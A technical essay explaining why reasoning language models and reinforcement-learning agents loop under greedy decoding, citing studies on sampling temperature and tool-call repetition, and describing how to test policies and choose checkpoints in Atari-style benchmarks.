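A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every possible next token v a score z_v, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(v) ∝ exp(z_v / T)

T is the temperature. As in the Atari tests, a higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly. Greedy decoding is argmax applied to tokens, and users usually request it by setting the temperature to 0. Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before sampling. *DoubtLess* (2026) gives two common rules for this. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

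In reinforcement-learning terms, the language model is the policy, the text so far is the state and the next token is the action. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer. Developers train many of them with methods such as GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), in which the model samples several responses to a problem and training makes the better ones more probable. Greedy decoding then uses a different policy from the one rewarded in training, just as argmax does with PPO. Other reasoning models learn by distillation, imitating responses from a stronger teacher model.

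### What developers advise

Alibaba's Qwen team recommends a temperature of 0.6, a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 20 when Qwen3 (2025) writes out its reasoning. In the documentation, the team tells users not to use greedy decoding, because it can cause "performance degradation and endless repetitions". NVIDIA's copy of the model card, *Qwen3 8B Instruct*, includes the same warning.

DeepSeek described the problem in its 2025 paper on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. According to *A State-Transition Framework for Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026), DeepSeek observed that sampling reduces repetition. The 2026 paper's own models scored higher at a temperature of 0.6 than with greedy decoding, mainly because they repeated themselves less.

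The advice for newer models is similar. The model card for Qwen3.6 (2026), quoted by PhilippeEiffel in *Inconsistent parameters recommendation*, suggests a temperature of 1.0 for reasoning tasks even with the chain of thought turned off. It also suggests a presence penalty of 1.5, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. The post points out that two sections of the card give different settings. Google's Gemini 3 models have a documented default temperature of 1.0, according to *3DCodeBench* (2026). *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports that providers usually suggest 0.6 to 1.

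### How often reasoning models loop

Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, measured repetition in nine open reasoning models. They used problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, and collected 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same sequence of 30 words or word pieces at least 20 times. When they tried a looser definition, 10 repetitions of a sequence of 10 words or word pieces, nearly all the extra responses they inspected were false alarms, such as responses that repeated a formula for good reason.

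| Model | How it relates to the others | Responses that loop at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 54% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | Distilled from QwQ-32B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | Distilled from QwQ-32B | 10% |
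| QwQ-32B | Teacher of OpenThinker3 | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Distilled | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | The same model after light reinforcement learning | 45% |

Looping decreased as the temperature rose and largely disappeared at the higher temperatures. Within each family, smaller models looped more. OpenThinker3-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion parameters, looped in 30% of its greedy responses, while its teacher looped in 4%.

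Harder problems also caused more loops. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the hardest problems and 13% of its responses to the easiest. The Phi-4 models were the exception and looped more often on problems they could solve, because they often found the answer and then kept repeating that they were about to present it.

Greedy decoding (temperature 0) was not perfectly repeatable in these tests. When QwQ-32B continued the same text five times, it produced two different continuations, presumably because of small rounding differences in the computation.

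### Why do they loop?

A student model that copied its teacher perfectly would loop as rarely as the teacher does. Pipis and colleagues therefore attribute students' extra looping to errors in learning. They trained small models from scratch on an artificial task to show how such errors lead to loops.

In this task, the model must walk from a start node to a hub and then along one of five paths, only one of which leads to the goal. At every node, the walks in the training data move towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jump back to the start with probability 0.3. The jump is easy to learn, but choosing the right path at the hub is hard. A model that can't tell the five paths apart splits the 0.7 evenly, giving each 0.14. Jumping back, at 0.3, is then the most probable single action, so greedy decoding goes back and forth between the start and the hub, the same problem as at the maze corner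 with two exits.

In general, suppose the easy action has probability p and the model can't distinguish the correct action from n − 1 others. The best fit to the training data gives the easy action p and each of the others (1 − p)/n. Greedy decoding picks the easy action whenever

p > (1 − p)/n

Pipis and colleagues call this risk aversion. If the model's choice at the hub depended only on the current node, it would leave the hub 70% of the time at T = 1, 58% at T = 0.6 and 10% at T = 0.2. At T = 0.2 it would jump back about nine times before leaving. The trained model, which could also use the earlier part of its walk, jumped back 6.2 times on average.

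With greedy decoding, the trained model reached the goal in 5.5% of tests, compared with 20% for picking a path at random. Sampling raised the model's success rate to at most about 20%, because the model kept choosing the same path after each return. When the training walks sometimes included wrong paths, the model reached the goal in 72% of tests at a sampling temperature of 1, but its walks were still 2.7 times as long as those of a perfect learner.

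A second experiment removed the difficulty. The training walks followed randomly chosen paths among the five and went back to the start after each wrong one. The trained model gave the paths nearly equal probabilities, but its slight preferences persisted from one visit to the next, so greedy decoding kept trying the same paths and reached the goal in 44% of tests. Sampling reached it in about 99%, with walks as short as a perfect learner's. Training on walks that favoured untried paths raised the greedy score to 100%, with no path tried twice. The model could avoid repeating paths because its own text records where it has been. The same kind of memory makes randomness unnecessary in the corridor with two identical cells.

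Raising the temperature therefore reduces looping without correcting the learned probabilities. This is enough if those probabilities are almost right, but if they are badly wrong, the model still wastes steps or fails. A test on a real contest problem supports this. Pipis and colleagues cut off a response by the student model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, where its final loop began, then sampled 50 continuations from the student and 50 from its teacher. At a temperature of 0.7, GPT-5, as the judge, found a key insight in 1 of the student's continuations and 34 of the teacher's. At 1.0, the counts were 8 and 32.

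Errors introduced after training have a similar effect. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) compressed models to two bits per weight. For the compressed Qwen3-32B, raising the temperature from 0 to 0.6 cut looping from 28.8% to 18.0% and improved accuracy from 60.6% to 65.0%. The compressed Qwen3-8B was too badly damaged for the higher temperature to help, and almost all its responses looped or reached the length limit at both temperatures.

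### When greedy decoding does as well or better

Some models lose little or nothing without sampling. In *3DCodeBench*, where models write code that generates 3D objects, Gemini 3 Flash and Pro scored about the same at temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1.0. However, greedy decoding (temperature 0) made the Flash models write much longer chains of thought, which raised the cost. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) measured how much five models gain on mathematics problems from reasoning step by step. Sampling at 0.7 instead of decoding greedily changed the average gain by less than one point, within the margin of error.

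Sampling can also reduce accuracy. *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) tested Phi-4 on writing out nested expressions and recovering them. Its accuracy was 35.7% with greedy decoding, 30.7% at a temperature of 0.4 and 13.9% at 1.0. Accuracy fell most on the most deeply nested expressions, from 34.6% to 12.7%, and barely changed on the simplest. These results resemble those from the maze with a long ledge.

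Very high temperatures are a poor way to reduce repetition. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) raised the temperature of four models to about 2. The models repeated whole responses less often, but most became much less accurate.

### Agents that repeat a failed call

A language model can also act as an agent that calls tools, for example to search files or run code. If it repeats a call that has just failed, nothing changes, as when the agent in the maze bumps into the wall. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Flash repeated an identical call in 30–45% of tasks on two question-answering benchmarks when it planned one step at a time. When it planned all its calls in advance, the rates were 1.9% and 5.9%.

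Three studies measured agents with and without sampling. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gave Qwen3-8B coding puzzles to solve through tool calls and replaced most of the model's earlier history with a summary. *ToolFailBench* (2026) tested how QwQ-32B uses tools, and *Scrouting* (2026) trained an agent to find the files relevant to a programming task.

| Study | Measure | Greedy | Sampled |
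|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Tasks with a repeated call | 57.3% | 63.3% (T = 0.7) |
| Chen and colleagues | Tasks solved | 25.1% | 29.3% (T = 0.7) |
| *ToolFailBench* | Runs that degenerate into repetition | 3.4% | 2.2% |
| *ToolFailBench* | Main tool-use score | 75.5% | 75.6% |
| *Scrouting* | Rate of finding the right files | 0.11 | 0.31 (T = 0.9) |

In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, sampling made repeated calls more common, yet the agent solved about 13 more of the 300 tasks, a difference that may be due to chance. The researchers counted a task as looping after a single repeated call with the same result, even if the agent then moved on. The sampled runs were also longer, at 17 steps instead of 15, which gave the agent more opportunities to repeat a call.

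Unlike the other gains, the large gain from sampling in *Scrouting* came from the agent returning a result more often. It returned one in 72% of tasks when sampling, compared with only 21% with greedy decoding. The results it did return were slightly better with greedy decoding.

Other comparisons link low temperatures to loops more directly. *Does This Action Still Explain the Task?* (2026) tested agents built on diffusion language models, which refine many tokens at once. The lower temperature led to more retries in 21 of 24 comparisons. In preliminary tests for *GPTNT* (2026), a benchmark based on a bomb-defusal game, agents got stuck repeating unproductive thoughts and actions at temperatures of 0.3 or below. But sampling doesn't reliably prevent loops. In the forum thread *Qwen/Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (and FP8) has landed*, a user reports that the model repeated the same tool call dozens of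 times at the recommended settings and at every other setting they tried.

Removing the loops doesn't necessarily make an agent more capable. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to prefer the actions that had ended its loops over the calls it had been repeating. The share of tasks with looping fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, but the success rate rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%. The same method raised the success rates of the larger Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B by about seven percentage points.

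The closest match to the maze is an experiment in Gumaan's *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), which gave a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, 24 office tasks with greedy decoding. When the transcript kept each failed call and its error message, 31% of the failed calls exactly repeated an earlier failure. Deleting the failed attempt to give the model a fresh start raised this to 80%, because the deletion restored the earlier text and greedy decoding then produced the same call. Blocking the exact wording of earlier failures cut the rate to 8%, but the agent solved 42% of tasks, the same share as before. Gumaan points out that sampling would provide the variation that deletion removes, but did not test this.

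Noise from outside the model can also break loops. In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) had GPT-4o solve a simulated mechanical puzzle and sometimes told it the opposite of what its action had done. It succeeded in 23% of trials when the reports were accurate. When 40% of reports were reversed, it succeeded almost three times as often and repeated action sequences less. Its performance fell again at higher rates of false reports. Each setting had only 30 trials, and they present the reduction in loops as a plausible but unproven explanation for the improvement.

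### Where the parallel breaks down

The agent at the wall returns to the same state after each bump, but a language model's text grows with every token, so a greedy model can leave a loop without any noise. On one contest problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B repeated a mistaken derivation two or three times under greedy decoding and then corrected it, though it got stuck again later. Gumaan's deletion experiment is an exception because the software restored the earlier text.

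The growing text can also make a loop harder to leave. Pipis and colleagues found that as a model repeats itself, the probability of repeating again rises towards 1. They reproduced this in the hub task by making one in a thousand training examples an endless loop. At T = 0.2, the average number of returns to the start rose from 6.2 to 33.5. The escape probability can therefore fall with each repetition, unlike at the wall, so a model that misses its early chances to leave may never do so, even with sampling.

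The problem also has a different origin. Pipis and colleagues' small models learned only by imitating example walks, and the OpenThinker3 models by imitating a teacher. None of these models explored at random for reward, so they can't have learned to rely on exploration noise. In the Phi-4 pair, light reinforcement learning left the rate of looping almost unchanged.

Reinforcement learning on sampled responses can even improve greedy decoding. *Beyond Sharpening* (2026) found that, before further training, two models scored lower with greedy decoding than with sampling at a temperature of 0.6. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 12.7% with greedy decoding and 31.5% with sampling, while R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B scored 61.7% and 73.3%. After only 25 steps of GRPO, the greedy score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on another set of problems rose from 9.4% to 63.4%. A related training method achieved about the same gain,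 partly by stopping the model from repeating the problem at the start of its response.

*Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (2026) tested models from the same two families after reinforcement learning. Greedy and sampled averages differed by at most 1.7 points for Qwen2.5-Math, but still by 12 to 18 points for DeepSeek-R1-Distill, because greedy decoding led to endless repetition. This gap doesn't by itself show that reinforcement learning caused the dependence on sampling, since *Beyond Sharpening* found that R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B already did worse without sampling before any such training.

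Reinforcement learning may not remove a language model's tendency to loop, just as PPO can fail to remove the loop at the wall. If the model rarely loops when it samples during training, looping rarely lowers its reward, so training does little to correct it.

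## How can one test whether a policy needs noise?

The most direct test is to freeze a policy, change only the noise and compare the scores. One run without noise isn't enough, because a low score could also come from a weak policy, a short time limit or an unusual starting state.

### A procedure

1. Save one checkpoint and stop all learning, so that no update to the weights can free a stuck agent.
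2. Draw a list of starting states and use the same list throughout.
3. Run the checkpoint from every start at several levels of action noise, including zero. For DQN this means several values of ε, for PPO several temperatures down to argmax, and for a robot several values of σ.
4. Measure the random floor with the same starts, code and time limit.
5. In every episode, record whether the agent ran out of time and whether it returned to an earlier state.
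6. Restore the action noise and vary the transition noise alone. Then switch both off together.

In step 3, the number of starts matters more than the number of episodes. When nothing is random, each start leads to a single trajectory, and repeating it adds no information. If one start in ten leads into a trap, a list of 29 random starts has a 95% chance of including at least one that does. If only one in a hundred does, the list needs 299. Atari tests often vary the start by idling for up to 30 steps. For a greedy agent in a game without sticky actions, this gives at most 31 different episodes. Machado and colleagues point out that idling at the start has no effect in Freeway.

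The choice of starts can also change a conclusion. Keshari compared two network designs on new levels of heist, using three draws of levels. The p-value for the difference ranged from 0.028 to 0.27 across the draws, so it fell on both sides of the usual 0.05 threshold. Keshari therefore fixes the draws in advance and averages over all three. Measuring the random floor on the same draws takes only minutes.

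One can check whether a "deterministic" setting still samples by running the policy twice from the same start with the transition noise off and comparing the actions. If the actions differ, either some randomness remains or rounding differences have changed the choice between nearly tied actions.

Repeated states are the most direct evidence of a trap. If the agent has no memory and neither it nor the environment is random, a single return to the same state proves that the agent will loop forever, and the evaluator can stop the episode there. The comparison must cover everything that affects what happens next, including the emulator's internal memory and the recent frames that the agent receives as input, because a screen can look unchanged while a hidden timer runs down. The evaluator can then force a random action in the repeated state and let the policy continue. If the agent usually goes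 on to reach the goal, the trap is shallow.

Step 6 is necessary because either kind of noise can hide a trap. The agent that pushes at a wall on an icy floor fails only when both kinds are turned off. Removing the slips also changes the task, so even the best policy for slippery Frozen Lake fails this part of the test.

### Reading the score against epsilon

The table gives the success rates of two agents in the maze. One gets stuck in the corner. The other never gets stuck but has to cross the dangerous 20-step ledge.

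| ε | Stuck agent, 200 steps allowed | Stuck agent, 27,000 steps allowed | Agent on the ledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.4% | 100% | 60.3% |
| 0.05 | 91.9% | 100% | 77.8% |
| 0.01 | 39.4% | 100% | 95.1% |
| 0.001 | 4.9% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| 0.0001 | 0.5% | 49.1% | 99.95% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

If the score holds steady as ε falls and then drops suddenly near zero, that suggests a trap. Exploration normally lowers the score because each random action is a chance to make a mistake, and this effect appears as a steady rise as ε approaches zero. An agent with both problems scores highest at an intermediate ε. If the curve is flat all the way to zero, noise has little effect on the score.

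The position of the drop depends on the time limit. If one of |A| actions frees the agent and the episode allows N steps, half of the stuck agents escape when

ε ≈ 0.69 |A| / N

This is about 0.014 for 200 steps and 0.0001 for 27,000. The values of ε tested should therefore be spaced by factors of about ten, continue well below |A|/N and include zero. With the 27,000-step limit, someone who tried only 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01 would get a perfect score each time and conclude that noise didn't matter.

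The size of the drop shows how common the traps are. If a tenth of the starts lead into one, the success rate falls only to 90%. A score below the random floor, such as argmax's in miner, also suggests traps.

A policy that normally samples its actions is worth testing with argmax plus a small probability ε of a uniformly random action, as well as at the range of temperatures. If a few random actions restore the score, almost any disturbance is enough to get the agent unstuck. If they don't but sampling does, the agent depends on the particular probabilities it has learned.

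### Time limits and stuck agents

Time limits can also affect the scores of agents that don't get stuck. Toromanoff and colleagues scored Rainbow on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is the human world record. Its mean score was 14.9% with a limit of 5 minutes per game, 17.1% with 30 minutes and 24.5% with no limit. In easy games where the agent never dies, the score grows with the time allowed.

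They recommend ending an episode when the agent has gone 5 minutes (18,000 frames) without any reward, instead of limiting its total length, though in practice they also set a limit of 100 hours. They introduced the rule because an emulator fault could freeze BattleZone, and less often Yar's Revenge, so completely that more than 20 hours of random actions neither earned a reward nor ended the game. A time-out alone therefore doesn't prove that the policy is at fault. If random actions from the same state don't help either, the software may be broken.

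The rule doesn't detect loops that earn rewards. In Bank Heist, Toromanoff and colleagues' agents collected the same bonus over and over until the game timed out. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a similar loop in Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent can stay in a treasure room and repeatedly collect 1,000 points. The study's evaluation software checks for consecutive rewards of exactly 1,000.

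Some agents learn to do nothing to avoid losing points. Toromanoff and colleagues report that agents in Tennis learn not to serve, since random exploration loses far more points than it wins. Like a trapped agent, such an agent runs out of time, but random actions should lower its score, whereas they raise a trapped agent's score.

### Tests that add noise

Many published tests add noise to the environment instead of removing it, to expose agents that have memorised a sequence of actions. One such agent, the Brute, treats the entire history of an episode as its state and stores every history it has seen in a tree. It calculates the best score reachable from each point by working backwards from the ends of the branches. It then follows the best sequence found so far, occasionally taking a random action to look for a better one. In an early comparison cited by Machado and colleagues, the Brute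 beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

Machado and colleagues ran it on five games for 50 million frames, with and without sticky actions:

| Game | Brute, no noise | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no noise | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
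| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute lost between 62% and 100% of its score, while DQN lost at most 11%. Sticky actions were present throughout learning in these experiments, so the figures show that the Brute can't learn well under noise. They don't measure what happens when noise disturbs a sequence learned without it.

Sticky actions don't expose every kind of memorisation. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues trained agents on small mazes with good objects to collect and bad ones to avoid. They used A3C, a relative of A2C that also samples its actions. The best agents earned the maximum reward of 2.1 on their training mazes, whether they had trained on 10 mazes or 10,000. On new mazes of the simplest type, agents with convolutional networks averaged −0.1 after training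 on 10 mazes, 1.2 after 100, 2.0 after 1,000 and 2.1 after 10,000.

The researchers then tested agents on their training mazes with sticky actions, random starting positions or both. Agents that failed on new mazes still scored highly in these tests, even when each object in the training mazes had been made good or bad at random, so that the agents could only memorise which was which. The Brute needs a stored history to repeat exactly, but these agents could see where a repeated move had taken them and carry on from there. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend testing on separate levels, even when the environment is noisy.

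Adding noise therefore exposes the Brute's dependence on determinism, while removing noise shows that the agent at the wall depends on it. An agent that has memorised whole mazes may pass both tests and fail only in a new maze.

### Epsilon in Atari tests

Published Atari tests often reduce ε without setting it to zero. The original DQN test of 2015 used ε = 0.05, up to 30 idle actions at the start and a limit of 5 minutes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) used the same settings for an improved version of DQN and remarked that some exploration during the test provides extra randomisation. This is a reasonable way to avoid repeating the same game.

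For a tuned version of their agent, van Hasselt and colleagues lowered ε from 0.1 to 0.01 at the end of training and used 0.001 in the test. Each test game began at one of 100 points taken from a human's play, a method introduced in *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) to see how agents cope with unfamiliar states. Tuning raised the median score from 88% to 117% of the human level. They also changed two other settings and report that every change helped, but they don't report how much each one, including the smaller ε, contributed.

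Papers sometimes compare agents tested with different values of ε. In its tests from human starting points, *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) used ε = 0.05 for plain DQN and 0.01 for DQN with the new method for choosing training data. Any difference between the two agents' scores therefore combines the effects of the method and the noise.

An ε of 0.001 later became common. The thesis *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (2023) follows the protocol used for Rainbow, which pauses learning every 250,000 steps and tests the agent for 125,000 steps at this ε. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) uses the same schedule and ε, with a limit of 30 minutes per game.

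Even ε = 0.001 leaves enough noise to hide a trap. The table assumes one decision every four frames and an agent that is stuck from the start until a particular action frees it:

| Test | Average number of random draws | Escapes if 1 action in 4 frees it | Escapes if 1 action in 18 frees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.05, limit of 5 minutes | 225 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| ε = 0.001, limit of 30 minutes | 27 | 99.9% | 77.7% |
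| ε = 0.001, ended after 5 minutes without reward | Up to 4.5 | 67.5% | 22.1% |
| ε = 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The move from 0.05 to 0.001 therefore did little to expose shallow traps, because the time limit also grew. The rule for stuck agents makes these traps much easier to see, although Toromanoff and colleagues did not propose it for that purpose.

### Scores from training or from a separate test?

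Machado and colleagues recommend reporting the average score over the last 100 training episodes instead of running a separate test, ideally at several points in training (they use 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames). They mainly argue that a reinforcement-learning agent should perform well while it learns. With a separate test at the end, an agent could spend all of training on exploration that earns no reward and still get a top score. Averages at several points also show how quickly an algorithm learns and whether its progress lasts. In the game Centipede, a SARSA agent's scores rose early and then collapsed, which reporting only each agent's best policy would hide, while DQN's scores peaked lower but were more stable.

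Toromanoff and colleagues agree, and the practice is still common. In *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, Castro (2025) describes the average return per episode throughout training as the usual measure for Atari. Castro also asks researchers to state the discount factors used in training and evaluation, since the two usually differ.

Keshari and Zhang and colleagues both argue for testing policies separately from training. Training scores come from levels the agent has practised on, and in the maze experiments, agents with nearly identical training scores performed very differently on new levels. A running average of training scores also combines results from many versions of the policy.

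You can't tell from training scores whether a policy depends on noise, because the noise is always on during training. A separate test can show this, but only if it removes the noise. Such a test doesn't measure how long the agent took to learn or how stable the learning was. It also takes extra time in the environment, which is expensive on real machines.

The two measures are the same if the agent trains without action noise. *NFQ2.0* tried this on the pole-balancing cart by setting ε to 0 throughout training. Each training run could then also test the previous policy, which could halve the number of runs needed. Learning was no slower, and this setting produced the most stable controllers. However, the rewards in that task guided the agent towards the goal, and the approach could fail where an agent has to find a distant reward by chance.

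### Which checkpoint should represent a training run?

A separate test requires choosing a checkpoint, and the last one isn't always the best. Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, compared three ways of choosing. One takes the last policy, another takes the policy with the best average over 50 recent training episodes, and the third takes the policy that does best in separate validation episodes. They trained PPO on seven continuous-control tasks with 30 random seeds each, and estimated the true return of every policy from 500 starting states. Validation used five episodes per tested policy and added about 20% overhead to training.

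They also measured how far each run had declined from its best point. On their scale, 0 means that the latest policy is the best so far, and 1 means that it has fallen to the run's average or lower. Validation helped most after large declines:

| Decline from the best policy | Validation beats the last policy | Validation beats the choice based on training episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 66% | 75% |
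| 0.25 to 0.75 | 95% | 88% |
| Above 0.75 | 100% | 92% |

The gains over simply taking the last policy were often small. Echevarrieta and colleagues divided each run into three stages, giving 21 combinations of task and stage. In 20 of them, the last policy's return was typically at least three quarters of the way from the worst return so far to the best. Choosing a policy by its training episodes was only slightly better than taking the last one. They also warn that smoothing a learning curve can hide both the peaks and the declines.

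These comparisons use returns that include the policy's own randomness, so they don't show which checkpoint is best without it. Suppose one checkpoint gets stuck in the maze corner and another turns north correctly but fails in 2% of episodes for some other reason. The first would be selected in validation at ε = 0.1, where it succeeds in 99.4% of episodes, although its success rate without noise is 0. Validation should therefore use the same rule for choosing actions as the final application.

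Picking the best of many noisy scores also exaggerates the result. van Hasselt and colleagues tested their agents every million steps over 50 million steps and kept the best of the 50 policies. If all 50 were equally good, single-episode scores had a standard deviation of 100 points, and each policy played five episodes, the winner's average would be about 100 points too high. Machado and colleagues point out that a second, independent evaluation avoids this bias. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* does this for Atari, choosing a checkpoint from 10-episode tests and then running it for 500 more episodes. If the agent and the environment are both deterministic, the second evaluation needs new starting states, since the old ones would reproduce the same inflated score.

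### Matching the test to the purpose

The training average that Machado and colleagues recommend is a good choice for comparing learning algorithms because it reflects learning speed and stability. The algorithms should have the same time limit and, as far as possible, the same action noise. Otherwise one may score higher only because its noise causes fewer mistakes or frees it from traps more often. If the claim is about the policies that the algorithms produce, researchers should also test frozen checkpoints.

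Predicting how an agent will perform in deployment requires testing the exact checkpoint with the same action rule and kind of environment, on starts or levels that were not used in training or selection. If the agent will sample its actions in deployment, the sampled score is the relevant one, even if the agent fails under argmax. If it will keep learning and exploring after deployment, its recent training score may be a better guide than any test of a frozen policy.

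To diagnose a failure, one should test the checkpoint that failed, even if an earlier one scores higher. The test should cover the whole range of noise levels and record repeated states, because an average score can't distinguish an agent that plays badly everywhere from one that plays well until it gets stuck.
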